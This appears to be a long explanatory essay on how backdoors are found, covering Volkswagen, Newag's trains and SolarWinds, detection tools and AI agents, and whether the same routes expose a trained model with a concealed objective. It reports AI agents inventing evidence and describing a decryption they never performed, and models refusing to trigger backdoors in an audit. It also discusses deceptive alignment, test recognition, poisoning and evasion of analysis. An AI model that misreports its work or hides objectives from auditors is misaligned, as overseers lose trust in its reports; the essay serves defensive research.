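An examiner without access to the firmware can still test whether a product behaves well only under the official conditions. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) suggests that if a car meets the emissions limit in the laboratory, small departures from the laboratory conditions should not make its emissions jump. Volkswagen's software broke this rule because it worked as expected only in or very near the official test.

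A fact sheet by ICCT (2019) describes how to look for such jumps. The examiner first confirms that the car works properly and that its road emissions differ from its approval results, then tests it in more depth on the road and in the laboratory. In two cars, emissions rose sharply in routine city driving and after small changes in air temperature. Some changes in behaviour seemed to depend on the length of the test or on how the examiners had prepared the car. The effects appeared to add up when several conditions changed together.

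The ICCT is right to call its findings "suspected" defeat devices, because a jump in emissions does not reveal its cause. The absence of a jump would not rule out a defeat device either. One of the loose profiles in the 2014 Passat matched ten different emissions tests, so a test with only slightly altered speeds might still have matched it. Driving the car on an ordinary road with corners would have been a better test. Kirill Levchenko, who worked on the firmware study, said in a UC San Diego news release that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore".

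### Newag's trains

Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), an independent maintenance company in Poland, serviced Newag's Impuls trains and then could not get them to start. RailTarget reports that SPS tried to tow one of them out of its workshop with a working Impuls, but the working train also stopped when staff coupled the two. Another Impuls stopped in much the same way at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of its trains out of service, the Lower Silesian railway had to change its timetable and find replacements.

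Newag said that a "safety system" was blocking the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS faced a contractual penalty of several thousand złoty a day, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the trains' software.

The failures already had a suspicious pattern. *Newag admits* (Woźniak, 2024) reports that the trains often broke down after maintenance at workshops not owned by Newag. A director of another operator, Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary meeting that his company had 23 types of vehicle and had seen the problem only in these trains. This suggested that the fault was in the trains rather than the workshops, but a workshop could still have made a mistake specific to one model.

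Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' onboard controllers and decompiled it. It found several conditions that would lock a train:

- the train had not moved for more than 21 days;
- its GPS position was within certain areas;
- the date fell within certain periods.

The locking conditions differed from train to train, but comparing them with facts outside the software made an innocent explanation much less likely. The GPS areas covered the sites of independent workshops. Train 31WE-015, which an independent workshop had been due to service in November 2021, locked itself on 21 November, unlocked on 1 December, and locked again from 21 December to 1 January. The second period may be a side effect of careless programming, since code that checks separately whether the month is at least 11 and the day is at least 21 would produce exactly these two periods.

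Dragon Sector also tested its reading of the code. The controllers store their settings separately from their software, and on most of the locked trains, changing particular settings values allowed the trains to start. Dragon Sector did not alter the software, because a new version would have needed certification before the trains could legally run on public tracks. It left 31WE-015 as it was because that train's lock depended on the date, not a stored value, and removing it would have required changing the software.

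Poland's national computer emergency response team judged the analysis trustworthy. Newag denied building in any locks. In April 2024 its spokesperson told Woźniak that the source code contained none, and pointed to a "theory" that the researchers had broken into the software and caused the faults themselves. Newag later undercut that theory by stating in its own lawsuit that Dragon Sector had installed no modified software. It had a legal reason to concede this, because the EU's highest court has ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors, and Newag was arguing that changing a setting is not a correction.

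The decompiled code shows that the trains contained locks, but not who wrote them. One clue is in the driver's display, which is separate from the controllers. It apparently showed a copyright infringement warning if a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, the same unusual condition used in the controllers. Newag referred to these warnings in its public statements, but told Woźniak that it did not know what triggered them because it had not written them. An independent expert could test this denial by compiling Newag's source code and comparing the result with the software on the trains.

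In Warsaw, Newag sued SPS and the researchers for almost six million złoty, about €1.4 million. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, Newag asked for a closed trial, but the judge refused. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova) reports that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the time the trains were out of use, and that Poland's competition authority and prosecutors had taken up the case.

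### SolarWinds' signed update

Volkswagen's and Newag's products had visible faults that somebody could investigate, but the backdoor in Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks, caused none. FireEye, an American security company, found it by investigating a break-in to its own network.

In November 2020, FireEye's systems raised an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Mandia (2021) explains in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. FireEye checked anyway and found that the employee had not registered a new phone. An intruder was logging in as the employee, so FireEye, which investigates computer break-ins, assigned about 100 people to find out how.

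Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, described the investigation at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). After thousands of hours, the investigators had exhausted their other leads, and the earliest trace of the intruder was on a server that ran Orion. So they took apart the software, which Mandia called "the last place you'd look". The update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and came to more than a million lines of machine instructions.

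The backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, was in one of Orion's plug-ins. Pearce's *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* describes it as about 4,000 lines of lightly obfuscated code. It was much easier to read than the xz backdoor, but few customers would have had reason to read the plug-in, which SolarWinds had signed on 24 March 2020 and distributed as an official update.

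Reading the code showed why testing the update would probably have missed it too. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) lists several conditions that had to hold before SUNBURST contacted its operators:

- the plug-in's file was at least 12 to 14 days old, with the exact limit chosen at random;
- the program that loaded it had the expected name;
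- the computer belonged to an organisation's Windows network;
- none of a long list of analysis tools was running.

A security team that installed the update on an isolated machine and watched it for a week would have seen nothing unusual. The code stored the tools' names as hashes, numbers computed from each name, so listing the file's readable text would not have revealed them. FireEye recovered some of the names by hashing likely ones and checking for matches.

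Once active, SUNBURST could run programs, copy and delete files, and restart the computer. It disguised its traffic as that of a legitimate Orion feature, the Orion Improvement Program. These functions showed that the software was the intruder's way in, not just something on the first server they had reached. Defenders also learned from the code that SUNBURST shut itself down permanently if the internet address it received from its operators' domain fell within certain ranges. According to Mandia's statement, FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy to disable SUNBURST using a shutdown feature in its code.

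FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day. SolarWinds then found a second hidden program on its own systems, which had inserted SUNBURST automatically while Orion was being built. The attackers had rehearsed in October 2019 by adding harmless code to see whether it reached the finished product. They left the stored source code alone, so reviewing it would not have exposed the backdoor. Checking the signature would not have helped either, because SolarWinds signed the file after the attackers had altered it. SolarWinds could have caught the change by building Orion again on a separate, clean system and comparing the two results, provided that its builds were reproducible. Its customers could not have done this because they did not have the source code.

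Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the backdoored updates between March and June 2020. The attackers went further into only a small share of these networks. Microsoft identified about 60 victims of this second stage, and the US government knew of about 100. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate committee that the evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence agency. FireEye's first clue was the phone that the intruders registered during the second stage, about eight months after SolarWinds signed the file. Most of the other customers had the same file on their servers but no suspicious login to investigate.

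## How well automated tools and AI agents find planted backdoors

A SolarWinds customer with no suspicious login to follow would have had only the file to examine, and few organisations can pay someone to read a million lines of machine instructions. Researchers have tried to automate the search. Some tools rank the text in a binary, and others run the program on huge numbers of generated inputs. More recently, researchers have given AI agents a binary and a decompiler. Most tests of these methods use backdoors whose location the testers already know, often because they planted them.

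### Ranking the text that controls a program

Listing the text strings in a firmware image doesn't show which ones matter. *Stringer* (Thomas, Chothia and Garcia, 2017) describes a tool that ranks each string by how much of the program an input can reach only by matching it.

Stringer first has to find the functions that compare text. It can't search for them by name, because makers often remove the names from firmware. It looks instead for functions that receive at least two arguments, one of them fixed data, and whose result the program checks against zero before it jumps. It then divides the program into blocks, which are stretches of instructions with no jumps in the middle, and works out which strings an input must match to reach each block. For every block, each of those strings earns this many points:

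```
instructions in the block × ln(1 + share / entrances)
```

Here `share` is the fraction of routes to the block that require the string, and `entrances` is the number of blocks that lead directly into it. If a block has 40 instructions and one entrance, and every route to it requires the string, the string gets 40 × ln 2, or about 28 points. If the block also has a second entrance that can be reached without the string, the string gets only 40 × ln 1.25, or about 9 points.

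Thomas, Chothia and Garcia ran Stringer on 2,451,532 binaries from 30 vendors' firmware, at an average of 1.31 seconds each. They searched the results for common names of privileged accounts, such as `admin`, and read the promising functions by hand. In a video recorder sold by QSee, Stringer ranked a login function third out of 15,669. If the username was `admin`, this function compared the password with six fixed values, including `ppttzz51shezhi`. As far as they knew, nobody had reported this backdoor before.

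They also rediscovered a known backdoor in Ray Sharp recorders and reported a third in a TRENDnet router, which accepted the username `emptyuserrrrrrrrrrr` with a matching password. Kokkonis and colleagues examined the TRENDnet code years later and concluded that this third find was a false alarm, because the code was a harmless way of handling accounts whose owners had left the username and password blank. Thomas and colleagues could not calculate a false-alarm rate because they had too few suitable, publicly available backdoors to test against.

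### Fuzzing for behaviour that does not fit

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching what it does. AFL++, a widely used free fuzzer, starts with a few sample inputs and changes them at random. It keeps any input that makes the program take a jump it has not taken before, and changes that input further.

A fuzzer that had to guess a whole password at once would almost certainly fail. A nine-character password such as `let_me_in` has 256⁹ possible values, or about 5 × 10²¹. AFL++ can split the password check into nine single-byte comparisons. An input with the right first character then reaches the second comparison, so AFL++ keeps that input and works on the second character. With 256 possibilities for each character, it needs at most 2,304 guesses.

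The harder problem is recognising the backdoor once an input has triggered it. Fuzzers normally detect crashes, but a well-made backdoor does not crash the program. Kokkonis and colleagues built ROSA to monitor system calls instead. These are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file, send data over a network or start another program.

One example is a version of sudo that the researchers backdoored to accept `let_me_in` as a password from any user. Suppose a user called bob asks sudo to run a command as alice. If he types an ordinary wrong password, sudo makes the system calls that print an error message. If he types `let_me_in`, which is also not his password, sudo makes the calls that start a new process owned by alice. Two wrong passwords should have the same effect, so the difference in system calls reveals the backdoor.

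For most programs, nobody has written down which inputs ought to have the same effect, so ROSA estimates this from the paths they take:

1. It fuzzes the program for one minute, which is usually too short to hit a backdoor, and stores inputs that took different combinations of jumps.
2. It fuzzes the program again for hours. For each new input, it finds the stored input that took the most similar path.
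3. It compares the types of system call that the two inputs caused, and reports the new input if there is any difference.

For example, a new input might take four jumps, while stored input A took two of them and stored input B took only one, so A is the closer match. If the new input made the program call `read` and `open`, and A made it call only `open`, ROSA reports the new input. An analyst then spends about two minutes tracing both runs and deciding whether the extra call amounts to unauthorised access. With ProFTPD, a file server that intruders had backdoored, the suspicious input contained the command `HELP ACIDBITCHEZ`, and the extra system calls switched to the root account and started a shell.

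### What ROSA found and missed

To test ROSA, Kokkonis and colleagues assembled a benchmark called ROSARUM, with seven real backdoors and ten planted ones. They fuzzed each program ten times, for eight hours each time. ROSA found all 17 backdoors at least once, and successful runs took an average of 90 minutes. It needed about 15 minutes to find the D-Link backdoor that Heffner had found by reading firmware, and under six minutes to find the vsFTPd backdoor triggered by a smiley. An analyst had to check an average of seven suspicious inputs per program.

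ROSA needed tailored sample inputs to find one of the 17 backdoors, which was in a Belkin router. It missed this backdoor in all ten runs with the standard samples for web servers, but found it in seven of ten runs when given samples aimed at the code that reads web addresses, a natural place to hide a trigger. Counting both sets of Belkin runs, ROSA succeeded in 156 of 180. In the 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never produced an input that triggered the backdoor, so ROSA had no chance to recognise it.

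On the same benchmark, Stringer was nearly 2,000 times faster but found only four of the 17 backdoors, and left an average of 308 strings to check. It listed 137 strings for the backdoored sudo and 113 for D-Link's web server, but neither list included the trigger. Stringer probably missed these triggers because it scores a string by how much code depends on matching it, and each of them leads only to a single step that skips the password check.

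Kokkonis and colleagues left the xz backdoor out of the benchmark because a fuzzer could not get past the backdoor's check for the attacker's private key. ROSA also does not compare running times, so it would have missed the half-second delay that Freund noticed.

ROSA also records the types of system call but not their details, so it could miss a backdoor that always made the same types of call as some normal behaviour, for instance by reading a different file. Kokkonis and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, though ROSA still caught several backdoors in the benchmark that used only common system calls. ROSA could not detect the Dual EC backdoor, because changing Juniper's constant adds no trigger and no new system calls. ROSA also varies only a program's inputs, so it would not meet a date condition like those in Newag's trains unless the tester changed the clock too.

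ROSA is also hard to use for auditing routers because it runs only programs built for Linux on Intel-type processors. The researchers had to adapt several of the real backdoors to run on that platform, and they could not do this for two video recorders.

### Comparing each new version with the last

In 2026 Kokkonis and colleagues followed ROSA with Lily, a tool for people, such as Debian's packagers, who already have an earlier version of a program. Lily fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. It reports an input only if the new version responds with a combination of system calls that it does not produce on a stored set of ordinary inputs, and that the old version does not produce on the same input.

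Requiring both conditions reduced the tool's false alarms to 4.3 per cent of runs on harmless releases. Requiring only the first produced false alarms in 20 per cent of runs, and requiring only the second produced them in 58 per cent, because legitimate releases often add new behaviour.

The test used the 13 programs in ROSARUM whose source code is public, so it did not include xz either. The researchers planted each backdoor in a single change to the source code (a commit) and in several full releases. They ran Lily 20 times on each version, harmless or backdoored.

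| | Backdoored versions: runs that raised an alarm | Harmless versions: runs that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Single commits | 233 of 260 (90%) | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) |
| Full releases | 828 of 1,000 (83%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

The results behind these averages varied widely between programs. Of the 43 false alarms on releases, 40 came from two releases of the sound library libsndfile, which Lily flagged every time. On backdoored releases, Lily caught the backdoor in every run for seven of the programs, but in only about 40 per cent of runs for libsndfile, the image library libpng and ProFTPD. The older releases of those three had less mature harnesses, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test.

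Lily also points to the responsible lines. The PHP releases in the test differed by an average of 2.1 million lines, and Lily's reports narrowed these to 11. For vsFTPd, it narrowed 1,407 lines to seven. All the reports pointed to code that revealed the backdoor.

The detection rates are probably higher than an auditor should expect against a careful attacker. ROSA had already found every backdoor in the test using the same fuzzer, so the test of Lily included none that a fuzzer cannot reach. Kokkonis and colleagues also found that their fuzzing covered an average of about 32 per cent of the changed code across 337 ordinary commits, and an attacker could put a backdoor in the rest. They reply that newer harnesses cover nearly all changed code, and that code which suddenly becomes hard to reach would stand out in a project's coverage reports. They suggest this may be why the xz attackers disabled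 the project's automated fuzzing.

An attacker could also tamper with the stored inputs so that Lily treats the backdoor's behaviour as ordinary. In tests, adding 100 inputs that triggered the backdoor cut detection to 54 per cent for commits and 46 per cent for releases. A stricter mode, which discards any stored input on which the two versions behave differently, restored the original detection rates but raised the false alarm rate on releases to 18 per cent.

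Lily compares a program's new version with its old one, so it cannot find a backdoor that was already in the old version. The researchers therefore recommend auditing the program once with ROSA and then using Lily on each update.

### AI agents with reverse-engineering tools

AI agents can both read and run the code, so they don't depend on hitting the trigger by chance. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents find backdoors this way, using a benchmark called BinaryAudit. The team, at the software company Quesma, included Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector, the group that examined Newag's trains.

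Researchers planted backdoors in four open-source network programs, including lighttpd, a web server, and dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses and looks up names. They gave AI agents the compiled programs without source code or function names, along with Ghidra and other free tools. In most tasks, an agent had to decide whether a program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that held it. Other tasks used clean binaries to measure false alarms. The researchers excluded programs written in Go because the free decompilers could not handle them, so the results apply only to programs that the tools can read.

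In a February 2026 benchmark, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49 per cent of the planted backdoors. On clean binaries, the models falsely reported problems 28 per cent of the time. The backdoors were not well hidden, and one of the benchmark's authors wrote on Hacker News that "the tasks here are entry level".

In one success, Claude Opus 4.5 followed much the same steps as a human auditor. The team had added a function to lighttpd that ran any command in a web request header called `X-Forwarded-Debug`. The model first searched the readable text for words such as "backdoor" and found nothing useful. It then listed the functions that each library imported and noticed that one library used `popen`, which runs shell commands. It traced the call to `popen`, decompiled the function around it and confirmed that the server used that function. The search took less than five minutes.

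An agent can find the right code and still miss the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6 did this with a seven-line backdoor in dnsmasq that passed part of an incoming network packet to a command shell. It found the function and the call to the shell, but concluded that this was probably dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts. It never checked where the command came from, and did not return to the function.

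### When a correct answer may be a guess

In Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, the results for Dropbear, a small SSH server, cast doubt on some of the model's successes. Opus 4.6 identified a backdoor in Dropbear's password-checking function in about two-thirds of its runs, but it also reported a backdoor in every run on the matching clean version. When the team put the backdoor in a different function, Opus 4.6 never found it.

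Hacker News commenter comex reran the first task and saw that Claude, before looking at the file, said it would examine the password check. BinaryAudit scores agents only on the function address they report, so an agent that always reports the password check could pass without working out how the backdoor works.

The scores also depend on how the testers run a model. GPT-5.2-Codex initially found 9 per cent of the backdoors. After a commenter objected that this did not match the model's known abilities, the team reran it on the highest reasoning setting, which uses more computation, and it found 46 per cent with no false alarms. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's leaderboard, lists a later model, GPT-5.4, at 18 per cent on the same setting. By late November 2026, the top score was still 49 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched it, with false alarms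 on 17 per cent of clean binaries. But the leaderboard included no models from that autumn, so it probably understates what the best agents could do by then.

GPT-5.2-Codex raised no false alarms, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the benchmark has only eight tasks with clean binaries. If the team ran each of them three times, as it usually did, that makes 24 runs. A model that raised false alarms 10 per cent of the time would still have an 8 per cent chance of raising none in 24 runs (0.9²⁴).

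### Newer models and real backdoors

Later benchmarks test how well agents understand unfamiliar binaries, a skill needed to find backdoors, but do not include a backdoor search. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tested agents on programs averaging nearly 17,000 lines, written from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training. The programs were compiled in different ways, and agents had six tasks for each binary. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six for 31.5 per cent of the binaries, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so for 26.9 per cent. With added protections against analysis, such as encrypted text and scrambled control flow, GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from 4.69 completed tasks per binary to 2.50.

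Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) breaks down results on the same benchmark by program type. On firmware, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 5.00 out of six and Claude Opus 5 averaged 4.67, though these averages come from only six binaries. On malware, they averaged 2.06 and 0.31, respectively. Agents therefore look more promising for the plain code in many routers than for code whose author expects it to be investigated.

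*Humans vs. Machines* (October 2026) compared nine agents with human reverse engineers on two small binaries. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood the binaries about as well as the best human. The strong agents kept fetching new parts of the program, whereas people reread code they had already seen. The agents' approach may suit a small program, but the agent that missed the dnsmasq backdoor needed to reread code. Larger programs may also be too long for a model to take in at once. Depending on the group of real-world binaries, between 1.9 and 39.1 per cent produced too much decompiled code even for a model with room for a million tokens (word fragments).

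A fluent report from an agent is poor evidence that it found anything. When the security company Quarkslab tested Claude agents, the agents' reports were equally confident whether right or wrong. In one test, the agents had to recover hidden text from protected binaries. Some of the binaries contained harmless code that checks whether the program is running in a debugger, and the agents repeatedly described this code as spyware or a backdoor, sometimes with invented evidence. In another test, an agent found a file with the answers and then described a decryption it had never carried out.

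Public accounts of real backdoors still credit people. For example, *Maybe the FCC was onto something* (Schenck, 2026) credits Jacob Baines with analyzing Zbtlink's routers. Analysts may have used AI agents without mentioning it, however. Among the tools tested here, Stringer has the clearest claim to finding a real, previously unreported backdoor, the one in QSee's recorders, but a person still had to search the results and read the code.

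### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Because most software has no backdoor, even a false-alarm rate of 4.3 per cent can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose that 1 release in 10,000 is backdoored and a distribution checks 10,000 releases with Lily. Lily would have an 83 per cent chance of catching the one backdoored release, and would raise false alarms on about 430 of the others. Only about 1 alarm in 520 would be real.

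| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 9,999 clean items | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily, commits | 90% | 0.2% | 20 | 1 in 23 |
| Lily, releases | 83% | 4.3% | 430 | 1 in 520 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on BinaryAudit | 49% | 17% | 1,700 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Same detection, with the false-alarm rate BinaryAudit's authors want | 49% | 0.001% | 0.1 | 5 in 6 |

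The last row shows why Grabowski and colleagues say that practical software would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001 per cent. Such a rate would be difficult to demonstrate, because a tester would need about 300,000 programs known to be clean, without a single false alarm, to be 95 per cent confident of it.

Lily's number of false alarms depends heavily on which programs a distribution checks. Excluding libsndfile, Lily raised 3 false alarms in 920 runs on releases. At that rate, it would raise about 33 in this example instead of 430. Running Lily again would not clear the two libsndfile releases, because it flagged them every time.

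The work each alarm creates matters as much as the number of alarms. Lily supplies an input that reproduces the suspicious behaviour and usually fewer than a dozen lines to read. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, as it does with ROSA, 430 alarms take about 14 hours, which is a reasonable amount of work for vetting 10,000 releases. If an agent gives only an address and an explanation, an analyst has to reverse engineer the function. Asking the agent to trigger the backdoor would filter out many false alarms, but a member of the BinaryAudit team wrote on Hacker News that many models refuse to do so on safety grounds. The work of auditing an AI model also depends on both the number of alarms and the time each takes to check, and a false alarm there can be harder to rule out.

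An alarm is much more likely to be real when the auditor already has a reason to suspect the release. If 10 of 100 suspect releases were backdoored, Lily would catch about 8 and raise about 4 false alarms on the other 90, so two out of three alarms would be real. SPS had even stronger grounds for suspicion when it hired Dragon Sector to examine Newag's trains.

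## Which discovery routes carry over to a trained model

An auditor who suspects that a trained model has a concealed objective can try a version of every route that exposed a backdoor in software. Most of these versions are weaker than the originals, but a few things are easier with a model.

| Route in software | Counterpart for a model | What is easier | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the binary | Studying the weights and internal activations | The model cannot detect that someone is recording its activations | A login function to start from, and an agreed translation from weights to aims |
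| Code review | Reviewing the training data and training steps | Much of the data is ordinary text, which another model can read in bulk | A line that states the behaviour |
| Comparing a release with its source | Repeating the training, or comparing saved versions | A fingerprint shows whether users get the model that the auditor tested | An exact repeat of the training |
| Following a slowdown | Looking for unusual internal activity | The auditor can record all of it | A difference in running time |
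| Noticing behaviour in the field | Testing in realistic settings | Tests are cheap, and each can start from the same state | Assurance that the model does not recognise a test |
| Fuzzing | Automated questioning | A second model can write the questions and judge the answers | Jumps and system calls to guide the search |

### Reading weights instead of machine code

Heffner could start with `alpha_auth_check`, the function that controlled access. A language model puts every input through the same layers of arithmetic, and its file has no separate part that determines whose instructions the model follows.

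A disassembler can also rely on the processor's manual, which gives each instruction a fixed meaning. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model's internal numbers represent, have no such manual. They can find patterns of activity that accompany a topic or a tone, but they have no agreed way to infer the model's goals from those patterns.

It is also hard to tell how well their methods work. Researchers usually try them on test models narrowly trained to have one hidden behaviour, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that such models make the methods look more effective than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared ways of training test models to show demographic bias in clinical reasoning. Models that learned from preferences between answers stayed closer to the original model than those that learned by imitating examples.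 An interpretability method may therefore succeed on a test model partly because of how that model was trained.

The slowdown that exposed the xz backdoor has no direct counterpart in a language model. A model usually does about the same amount of arithmetic for each word fragment it writes, so a hidden condition in its weights need not take extra time. But Freund also compared the path a slow run took through the code with that of a fast one, and an auditor can similarly compare a model's internal activity on different inputs.

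### Reviewing the training data

Training data is the closest thing a model has to source code, and reviewing it can reveal what questioning the model does not. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. They then had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 randomly chosen training conversations were. It flagged planted examples, whereas questioning the trained models had revealed nothing unless the auditors knew which politician to ask about.

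The planted examples were common, however. In the most diluted data they made up 3.125 per cent, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three. The ratings also became less precise as the share fell. A real attacker might need far fewer. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. They then suppose that the same number would work on a much larger model, trained on 100 trillion tokens:

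- At 1,150 tokens each, the 250 documents come to about 287,000 tokens, or one in 350 million.
- A filter that caught 99.9 per cent of planted text would force the attacker to plant a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens.
- That would still be less than 0.0003 per cent of the data.

If the same filter wrongly rejected just 0.1 per cent of harmless text, it would throw out 100 billion tokens.

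Planted data may not look suspicious either. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait generates text unrelated to it, and a second model trained on that text acquires the trait. This works when both models derive from the same original. The text resembles the test files in xz, which reviewers could see without knowing their purpose. Banerjee and Aarne think searching for the data behind a particular suspected behaviour would be easier than filtering out everything harmful. An auditor with a specific complaint therefore has an advantage, as the researchers who examined the Fiat 500X did.

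### Repeating the training and keeping records

Unlike a reproducible build, training normally involves some randomness that developers do not fully control, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights without any tampering. Banerjee and Aarne point out that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering.

One substitute is a complete record of the training run, with the weights before and after each step, the random seeds and the batch of data used. But a model with 5 trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would take a million terabytes. A more practical record would be a set of occasional saved versions, or checkpoints, each with a digital signature and notes on its data, settings and test results. It would also list every filter applied to the data and the model that wrote any generated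 text.

With such a record, an auditor could test successive checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared, then look at the data added in between. Thomas and Francillon recommend a similar approach for doubtful code. After training, a fingerprint of the weights can show that nobody has swapped the approved model for another. But it would not reveal an objective the model acquired earlier, just as SolarWinds' signature did not reveal what the attackers had added before signing.

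Records of the final training run may not go back far enough to show where a backdoor came from. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* recounts a 1984 demonstration by Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, of a compiler that added a backdoor to any login program it compiled and the same ability to any new compiler. The source code of the login program and the new compiler could both be clean. Developers now train new models partly on text from older ones, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass on a hidden loyalty in this way. Someone able to read machine code could still find Thompson's backdoor in the binary, but the skill of reading model weights is much less developed.

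### Watching what the model does

A model's behaviour is the easiest thing to examine. SPS had only a few trains to test, and each could be in only one place at a time, but an auditor can run a model thousands of times from the same starting state and change one word in each run.

It is harder to know what to change in a model's input. AFL++ could work out a password one character at a time because each correct character made the program take a new jump. In a black-box audit of a model, nothing comparable shows that an input is getting close to a trigger. ROSA's other idea, that inputs differing only in some irrelevant way should have the same effect, does carry over. Lamerton and Roger used it when they replaced the favoured politician with others and checked whether their model's behaviour changed.

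The xz backdoor checked a handful of settings to detect whether it was being examined, and Volkswagen's software checked speed and distance. A language model could use anything in its input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists possible triggers that include a combination of ordinary terms, a date, the name of a connected tool, and information built up over several turns of conversation. If the model works as an agent, someone could put the trigger condition in the agent's stored memory, a plug-in or a configuration file instead of the weights. Testing the model alone in a chat window therefore cannot establish that it is safe to use in another system.

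### The case for treating deception as a backdoor

A model that recognises tests might behave well in training to get a chance to behave differently later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats this as a special kind of backdoor. A model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the original program, and the deceptive model to the backdoored one. The trigger is any clue that training is over, and the training process takes the attacker's place.

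Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the comparison into a game:

1. The attacker chooses how ordinary inputs are distributed, and an original function that answers 0 or 1 to each input.
2. A random draw from the ordinary inputs picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function. It must answer the trigger differently from the original, but may disagree with the original on no more than a small fraction of ordinary inputs, called ε.
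4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function and run it on other random inputs. The defender's task is to judge one input as it arrives, as a monitoring system would, not to certify the function as clean.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is drawn at random. Suppose two login functions differ only in how they treat one password. Nothing about them shows which is the original, so an attacker who could choose the trigger could treat either one as the backdoored version of the other.

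A defender with unlimited computing time wins with high confidence if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions, and otherwise cannot be sure of winning. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For a neural network, it is similar to the number of weights.

The defender can win by collecting the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, training a fresh model on them, and checking whether that model gives the same output as the suspect function on the input in question. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000, ε is one in 10 million, and the defender collects 100,000 outputs. The chance that any of them has been altered is at most 1 per cent, and so is the chance that the fresh model mispredicts the original function's output (1,000 divided by 100,000). The defender is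 therefore right at least 98 per cent of the time, and can do better by training several models and taking a majority vote. If ε were one in 1,000, any sample large enough to learn from would probably contain altered outputs.

The Alignment Research Center concedes that this method may not work against a deceptive model. The trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about whether it was in training, so it would not be a random input. The training that produced the deception could also produce it again in a fresh model.

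### Detecting a trigger from the path it takes

Christiano and colleagues found a way to defend decision trees, a simple kind of program, without retraining. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are random strings of bits, and the backdoored tree disagrees with the original on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰.

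A leaf 20 questions deep receives one random input in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. With at most 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 1,000 ends up that deep. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves as the trigger. If both leaves were at most 19 questions deep, the trees would disagree on at least one input in 2³⁸, which is too many, so at least one of the leaves must be 20 or more questions deep. The trigger was a random input to the original tree, so it rarely reaches a leaf that deep there. The deep leaf is therefore nearly always in the backdoored tree, and the defender only has to count the questions and report any input that needed 20 or more.

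Defences like this one would suit a deceptive model better, because they look for the mechanism that recognises the trigger. But there are few examples, and the idea already has difficulty with slightly different programs. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that give different outputs on only one input. Every step of the backdoored formula still receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so an auditor looking for rare activity would find none without first rewriting the formula.

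The defender's position is worse for programs in general. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can win the game against any defender with realistic computing time. The attacker starts with a program whose answers depend on a secret key, changes its answer to one input, and scrambles the program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently find the change without the key, though it is easy to find with it. Hilton (2024) concludes from this in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that defenders should look at the training data, and at the model during training, to see when a backdoor is inserted.

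### Planted backdoors that no efficient test can find

Judging single inputs matters because certifying that a whole model has no backdoor can be impossible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can tell any customer how to change a few insignificant digits of an application to get the loan approved.

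"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. No efficient method can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. (Efficient means that the running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.)

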